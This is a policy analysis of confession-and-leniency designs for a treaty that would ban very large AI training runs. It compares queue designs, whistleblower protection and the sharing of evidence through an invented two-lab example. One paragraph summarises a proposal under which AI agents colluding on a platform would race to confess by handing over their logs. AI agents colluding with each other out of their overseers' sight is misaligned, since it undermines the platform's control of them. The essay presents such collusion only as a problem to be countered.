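*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty. It would ban any training run (the computation that gives an AI model its abilities) of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Smaller runs, down to 10²² FLOP, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. An international Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee it.

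Article X protects people who report breaches in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them, treat gagging clauses in their contracts as void, and offer them and their families asylum. The international body would run confidential channels with the option to report anonymously, and each government would set up its own channels "interoperable" with these. The draft does not explain whether "interoperable" means only that reports can pass between channels, or also that a report's date in one channel would count in another.

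Articles II to XV offer no immunity to a company that confesses. It is unclear whether they protect individuals who took part in a breach. The draft forbids retaliation, including "civil or criminal actions", so a researcher who had worked on a banned run could argue that he cannot be prosecuted after reporting it. A prosecutor could reply that charging him for his own offence is not retaliation.

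This uncertainty could affect many reporters. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that 20–33% of the whistleblowers studied were complicit in the wrongdoing. The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% a financial one, although rewards were rarely available.

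Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so nearly everyone in the sample got attention. The figures are weak evidence about people who kept quiet. Beri and Baker recommend rewards at least as generous as the 10–30% of penalties that two American financial regulators pay, along with legal protection, anonymous reporting and a well-staffed office. None of their ten recommendations would give leniency to a company that confessed.

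Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat whistleblowers as one of six ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement. The others are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. To stop a company or government from blocking reports, they suggest that companies regularly send employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by a longer stay. They consider this programme fairly ready to use but are unsure how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are.

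### Proposals closer to leniency for companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer to leniency for companies. It describes a safe harbour, modelled on existing regimes, in which a company can get a lower penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The safe harbour excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases, which could well include a banned training run that a company had deliberately hidden. It also creates no race to confess, because the description does not mention having to be first.

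In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose a race to confess among AI agents. The first agent to leave a collusive arrangement and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and later ones would receive less leniency. The proposal concerns how a platform controls the software running on it and does not cover the liability of the companies that own the software.

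Another approach is to make reporting compulsory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that governments require companies, and enable citizens, to report harm caused by AI. A similar duty for treaty breaches would make failing to report a breach a second offence. This duty could work alongside leniency, much as the US Antitrust Division gives immunity only to companies that report promptly. Without leniency, a company that had already broken the treaty might see little reason to report it.

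### Whom a company could tell today

Some national reporting channels already exist. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2019 directive that requires member states to provide safe channels for reports both inside organisations and to outside authorities. These rules also protect individuals.

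A company may find it harder to know whom to approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only nine dedicated AI regulators, and none of them, including the EU's AI Office, had a stated duty to monitor a prohibition. Where the rules provided for monitoring, over half left it to the regulated party. Only 14% named somebody else, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore. A confession queue needs an office to run it, and many countries would have to choose or create one.

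Regulators may also reward candour informally. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes one policy under which organisations that report themselves can expect the regulator to take this into account when it decides how to respond. This is a weaker promise than immunity, because a company can't know beforehand how much confessing will help it.

An AI company could also face enforcers outside the treaty. For example, a state government might sue it over damage its AI agents had caused, while a consumer-protection agency investigated what it had told its customers. Immunity under the treaty would not stop either case unless the treaty, or the national law implementing it, extended the immunity to such cases.

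### Two labs and three filings

The analysis from here on is original, and the facts of the example are invented. Lab A and Lab B secretly trained a model together with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Both used data centres in country X without its government's knowledge. Regulator X can fine each lab €400 million. The international body can bar a lab from approved training runs, which would cost it €600 million. Each authority waives its penalty for the first lab to confess to it and gives the second no reduction.

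One morning, both labs lose their nerve:

- **09:00:** Lab A files with the international body.
- **09:20:** Lab B files with regulator X.
- **10:00:** Lab A files with regulator X.

If both labs later supply the evidence they promised, the result depends on how the treaty has arranged the queues:

| Design | Who gets immunity from the body | Who gets immunity from X | Lab A loses | Lab B loses |
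|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate queues** | A | B | €400 million | €600 million |
| **Summary filings, and the body takes the case** | A | X takes no action | Nothing | €600 million |
| **Summary filings, and X takes the case** | The body takes no action | B | €400 million | Nothing |
| **One-stop marker** | A | A | Nothing | €1 billion |
| **A queue at the body alone, which X must honour** | A | A | Nothing | €1 billion |

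### Separate queues and summary filings

Separate queues require the least from governments, because each authority has to keep its promises only to the labs that apply to it. Lab A's marker at the body would cover the whole training run, while Lab B's marker at X could cover only what happened in that country. Only the authority that received a confession would see it, unless the lab signed a waiver.

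The drawback is a split outcome like DHL's, in which Lab A is the body's main witness and a defendant in X, and Lab B is in the opposite position. Each lab's lawyers would worry that frank testimony to one authority could help the other punish their client.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the two confessions would not stay separate for long anyway. A government that discovers a banned run has to report it to the international body, so X would have to pass on what it learned from Lab B. The body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, so if X were an American regulator, Lab A's confession could reach the US government before Lab A contacted X.

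This would make it hard for the labs to confess to one authority and stay silent before the other, as firms sometimes do in Choi and Gerlach's model. They would have to confess to both or neither, and might well choose neither if they thought discovery unlikely. For separate queues to work, the treaty would need to bar X from using Lab A's confession to the body to punish Lab A, though investigators could still use it to stop the run.

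Summary filings would work as they do in the EU, with the body acting as the Commission and X as a national authority. The treaty would have to require X to accept Lab A's short filing and honour its date. Both filings would have to describe the same run, listing the same sites, dates, participants and approximate amount of computation. The body and X would both see that Lab A had confessed, though X would get few details at first.

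None of this helps Lab A in the example, because its short filing reached X at 10:00, forty minutes after Lab B's. To be first, Lab A would have had to send that filing within twenty minutes of going to the body. That is realistic for a one-page description, so a lab does better under this system if its lawyers prepare both filings before sending either.

The more serious weakness is that Lab A can't predict who will take the case. It loses nothing if the body does and €400 million if X does. In the EU, the Commission can settle this by opening proceedings, which removes the case from national authorities. Scher and colleagues give their international body no similar power and leave penalties for companies to governments. If X could act regardless of the body's decision, summary filings would save Lab A some paperwork but leave the labs with the same losses as separate queues.

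### One date for every queue

A one-stop marker would protect Lab A at X from 09:00, an hour before X heard from it. Each regulator would have to promise to honour times recorded by somebody else, and to check the shared register before telling any lab that it was first. If an official at X told Lab B at 09:25, without checking, that nobody was ahead of it, X would owe immunity to both labs.

If Lab B had reached X at 08:50, as it easily could have, it would have kept first place there, because Taladay's plan for cartels leaves earlier national markers in place. The outcome would again be split. A new treaty could avoid this by making a filing with any authority count everywhere, which would put Lab B first at both. Regulators would then have to enter every filing in the register within minutes.

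The marker has to let an official in X recognise the run. A cartel applicant can name a product, such as car mirrors, but two labs may describe the same training run in very different ways. Lab A might report training a new model, while Lab B reports modifying an old one, for which the draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. If X concluded that there were two breaches, it might put Lab B first for one of them. It would be safer to identify the run by where and when it took place, which chips it used and who took part.

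The filing also has to serve authorities with different needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), domestic regulators and treaty inspectors need substantially different things from controls built into chips. They probably need different things from confessions too. Regulator X needs to know which company broke which national rule, while the treaty body needs to know whether a government has failed to keep its promises. A short common form could hold the confessor's place in the queue, and each authority could ask for more evidence later.

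The marker should also record which limits applied. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the international body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. Lab A should not lose its place in the queue because the definition of a banned run changed while the lab was collecting evidence. American cartel markers already give applicants similar protection against changes in policy.

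The register could keep Lab A's filing sealed instead of alerting every regulator. When a regulator asked, it would disclose only whether anybody had already confessed to the run. Regulator X would ask at 09:20, when Lab B arrived, and would learn that somebody had confessed first. This would reduce the risk of leaks, which worried officials about the cartel proposal, but regulators that nobody had approached would start their own investigations later than if they had been alerted.

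A lab might still file a marker for "all training since 2025" to block everybody else, so the register should reject any filing that does not identify a particular run. The filing date also would not bind a country outside the treaty or a domestic enforcer that the treaty did not cover.

### A queue run by the international body alone

If the body kept the only queue, X would turn Lab B away at 09:20 and tell it to apply to the body, where it would be second however quickly it applied. The treaty would still need a rule for filings sent to the wrong place. If Lab B had filed with X at 08:50 and X had forwarded the filing at 09:10, Lab B would be first only if the filing kept its original time.

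The marker could contain more detail than in the other designs, because it would go to only one office. But governments would have to give up more. They would have to promise not to punish a lab to which the body had granted immunity, and make that promise binding on their prosecutors, courts and regional authorities. Otherwise X could fine Lab A €400 million for what it had confessed to the body.

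Scher and colleagues' draft adds a political risk. Either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions, so a lab in California would need both its own government and that government's main rival to accept its immunity. A government could also leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends allowing withdrawal after only four months. A lab would want the treaty to include a clause preserving its immunity if its government leaves.

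Of the four designs, the one-stop marker seems the best compromise for this breach. It protects Lab A as well as the body's own queue does, but lets each government keep its penalties and judge the evidence for itself. It also requires less trust in the body, which would have to record times accurately and keep secrets but would not have to decide on every government's behalf who deserved immunity.

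### Stopping the run without warning the other lab

A cartel authority can give a company a month to perfect its marker because the main harm in the meantime is a few more sales at inflated prices. In that time, a banned training run could far exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it in about 1.2 days, so a thirty-day run on those chips would use about 26 times the limit.

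The draft therefore requires a government that discovers a banned run to halt it. But if Lab A switches off its half of a joint run, Lab B will probably notice within minutes and could start deleting files. Cartel authorities can often avoid this problem by letting an applicant keep attending meetings.

International inspectors might arrive too late to prevent this. Under the draft, the Executive Council would first have to agree unanimously to inspect Lab B's site, and the host government would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but Lab B could delete files without anyone leaving the building. Regulator X might be able to enter the same morning. That is a good reason to involve national regulators even if the body keeps the only queue, and to let Lab A continue its half of the run for the few hours they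 need to arrive.

### When the regulator's own government took part

Competition authorities may disagree about whom to punish, but a company can normally assume that the authority it confesses to did not help run the cartel. That assumption may fail under an AI treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments to be involved in major future AI projects and treat well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement.

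Suppose X's defence ministry had ordered the banned run. Lab B's confession at 09:20 would go to a government that already knew about the run. Regulator X could give Lab B immunity, never investigate, and tell Lab A at 10:00 that it was too late. It could also charge Lab A's managers with revealing state secrets. A single marker that alerted every regulator would be worse, because it would send Lab A's confession to the government that broke the treaty.

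A sealed marker would help here. Lab A could ask the body to tell X nothing during its investigation, and the marker's 09:00 time would still count in X afterwards. If X turned out to have been protecting its own project, a place in X's queue should not block anyone elsewhere.

This would work for most countries but not for the United States and China, the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids the body to withhold information from either country and lets either block an inspection. The rule against withholding information is useful because neither government would trust a body that might hide evidence from it. But an American lab that admitted to a secret American project would be confessing to the American government. Drafters would have to choose between full disclosure to both governments and confidentiality for those who confess, or let the body keep a reporter's identity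 secret even from the Council's members.

### Evidence that is dangerous to share

Evidence of a cartel is mostly emails and meeting notes, which officials can read without adding to the harm, but evidence of a banned training run could include the model itself and the methods behind it. If Lab A sent these to the body and six regulators, it would spread the technology that the treaty was meant to contain. Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft forbids sharing prohibited research, so a careless confession could be a new breach.

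The marker need not contain anything dangerous. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could compare a company's claims using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, which changes if anybody alters the file. Lab A could use hashes in its confession too. At 09:00 it would file a plain description of the run with hashes of its training code, logs and model. The files would stay under seal in Lab A's building, where inspectors would later examine them and confirm that they matched the hashes.

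A hash proves that a file has not changed since 09:00, but not that the file is genuine or that Lab A has left nothing out. The inspectors would have to check the logs against chip records and power use, and perhaps repeat part of the training on computers that both sides trusted. This could take weeks, so the deadline for perfecting the marker should depend on when the inspectors get access, which Lab A does not fully control.

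Leniency applicants must not destroy evidence, but a government might reasonably want a dangerous model deleted at once. The treaty should specify who decides whether to delete the model. Otherwise, a lab might delete its best evidence in good faith and lose its immunity for doing so.

### A body with no penalties to waive

In the example, the international body could impose its own €600 million penalty. Existing proposals have weaker enforcement. In Scher and colleagues' draft, governments punish companies, while the Executive Council acts against governments. It can require more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Finke assumes an even weaker system, in which the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

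A body with no power to punish Lab A cannot offer it immunity. Lab A would file there only if filing helped it elsewhere, for instance by securing its place in X's queue. This is another reason to use the body as a register and leave penalties, and the power to waive them, to governments.

Alternatively, the treaty could give the body control over labs' access to monitored clusters and their approval for training runs. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips must be in a monitored facility, and medium-sized training runs need approval. A lab denied both could do little AI work. The body could promise the first lab to confess that it would keep both while it cooperated.

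Confessing could also harm a lab's own country. If the Executive Council held X responsible for failing to stop the run, X might face sanctions because its labs had told the truth. The draft also lets other countries, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the facilities where the forbidden work is taking place. A government facing these risks would have a strong incentive to keep its labs quiet. The treaty could reduce that incentive by treating a country more leniently if its regulator passed on a confession within a day, even if earlier monitoring had failed.

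### A lab that acted alone

Fixing prices takes at least two companies, but one lab can carry out a banned training run by itself. A lab that acted alone would not have to fear that a partner might confess first, so a rule that rewards only the first confessor would put no pressure on it.

Other people would still know about a breach. A lab needs chips, electricity and data centres, so a confession queue could be open to suppliers and data-centre owners that knowingly helped. The lab's own staff are a larger threat to secrecy. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. If each person on a team that size had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 76%. With a team of 20, it would fall to about 10%. However, staff would not act independently, and a lab would choose its most loyal staff for a secret project.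 Baker and colleagues also warn that AI systems may take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report a breach.

For a lone lab, then, the decision depends mostly on the chance of discovery. Suppose Lab A would lose €1 billion if caught, and €200 million in lost work and reputation if it confessed and received immunity. It should confess only if it puts the chance of discovery above 20%. Leniency can't make up for weak inspections here, because a lab that expects no one to find its run has no use for immunity.

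The problem may get worse. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computation at which a control policy stops working. They point out that if dangerous models come to need less computation, more actors will be able to break an agreement. Smaller runs would also be harder to find, so governments would need confessions more, while labs would have less reason to confess.

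For a lab that breaches the treaty alone, a safe harbour like the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* would work better than a race to confess. The treaty could offer full immunity for a breach reported within, say, a week of its discovery by senior managers, and a reduction in penalty that shrinks each week after that. The deadline would put pressure on the lab to confess, as the risk that a rival will confess first does in a cartel. It would do little about a run that the managers had ordered themselves, since they would know about the breach from the first day and would probably expect to keep it secret.

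### Staff who need protection from their own state

An employee who helps his company confess to a cartel mainly wants to avoid prosecution and keep his career, but a researcher who reveals a secret government project may need to leave the country. Scher and colleagues therefore propose asylum, which would also cover family members and close associates endangered by the report.

It is less clear whether the offer would cover everyone involved in a company's confession. If Lab A's directors decide to file, two hundred engineers become potential witnesses without having chosen to. Those who later give evidence in good faith might qualify as whistleblowers, but those who say nothing might not, even though their government could still suspect them. The treaty should protect the engineers from the moment the company files.

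Interviews need the same care. The draft would let a researcher's home state watch over some interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. That is reasonable if the company broke the treaty without the government's knowledge, but if the government was involved, the researcher would have to speak in front of its official. If researchers regularly visited an office run by the inspectors, as Baker and colleagues propose, they could at least report a breach without their government knowing at which visit they did so.

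Moving people to safety takes far longer than filing a marker. Lab A could lose its place in the queue if it waited until its most exposed staff were abroad, but filing sooner could put them in danger. The sealed marker again avoids this problem by letting Lab A secure its date at 09:00 and name its witnesses only after they have left. A company can't move its data centres abroad in the same way, so even a lab that was first in every queue might decide that its government could do it more harm than the treaty could prevent.
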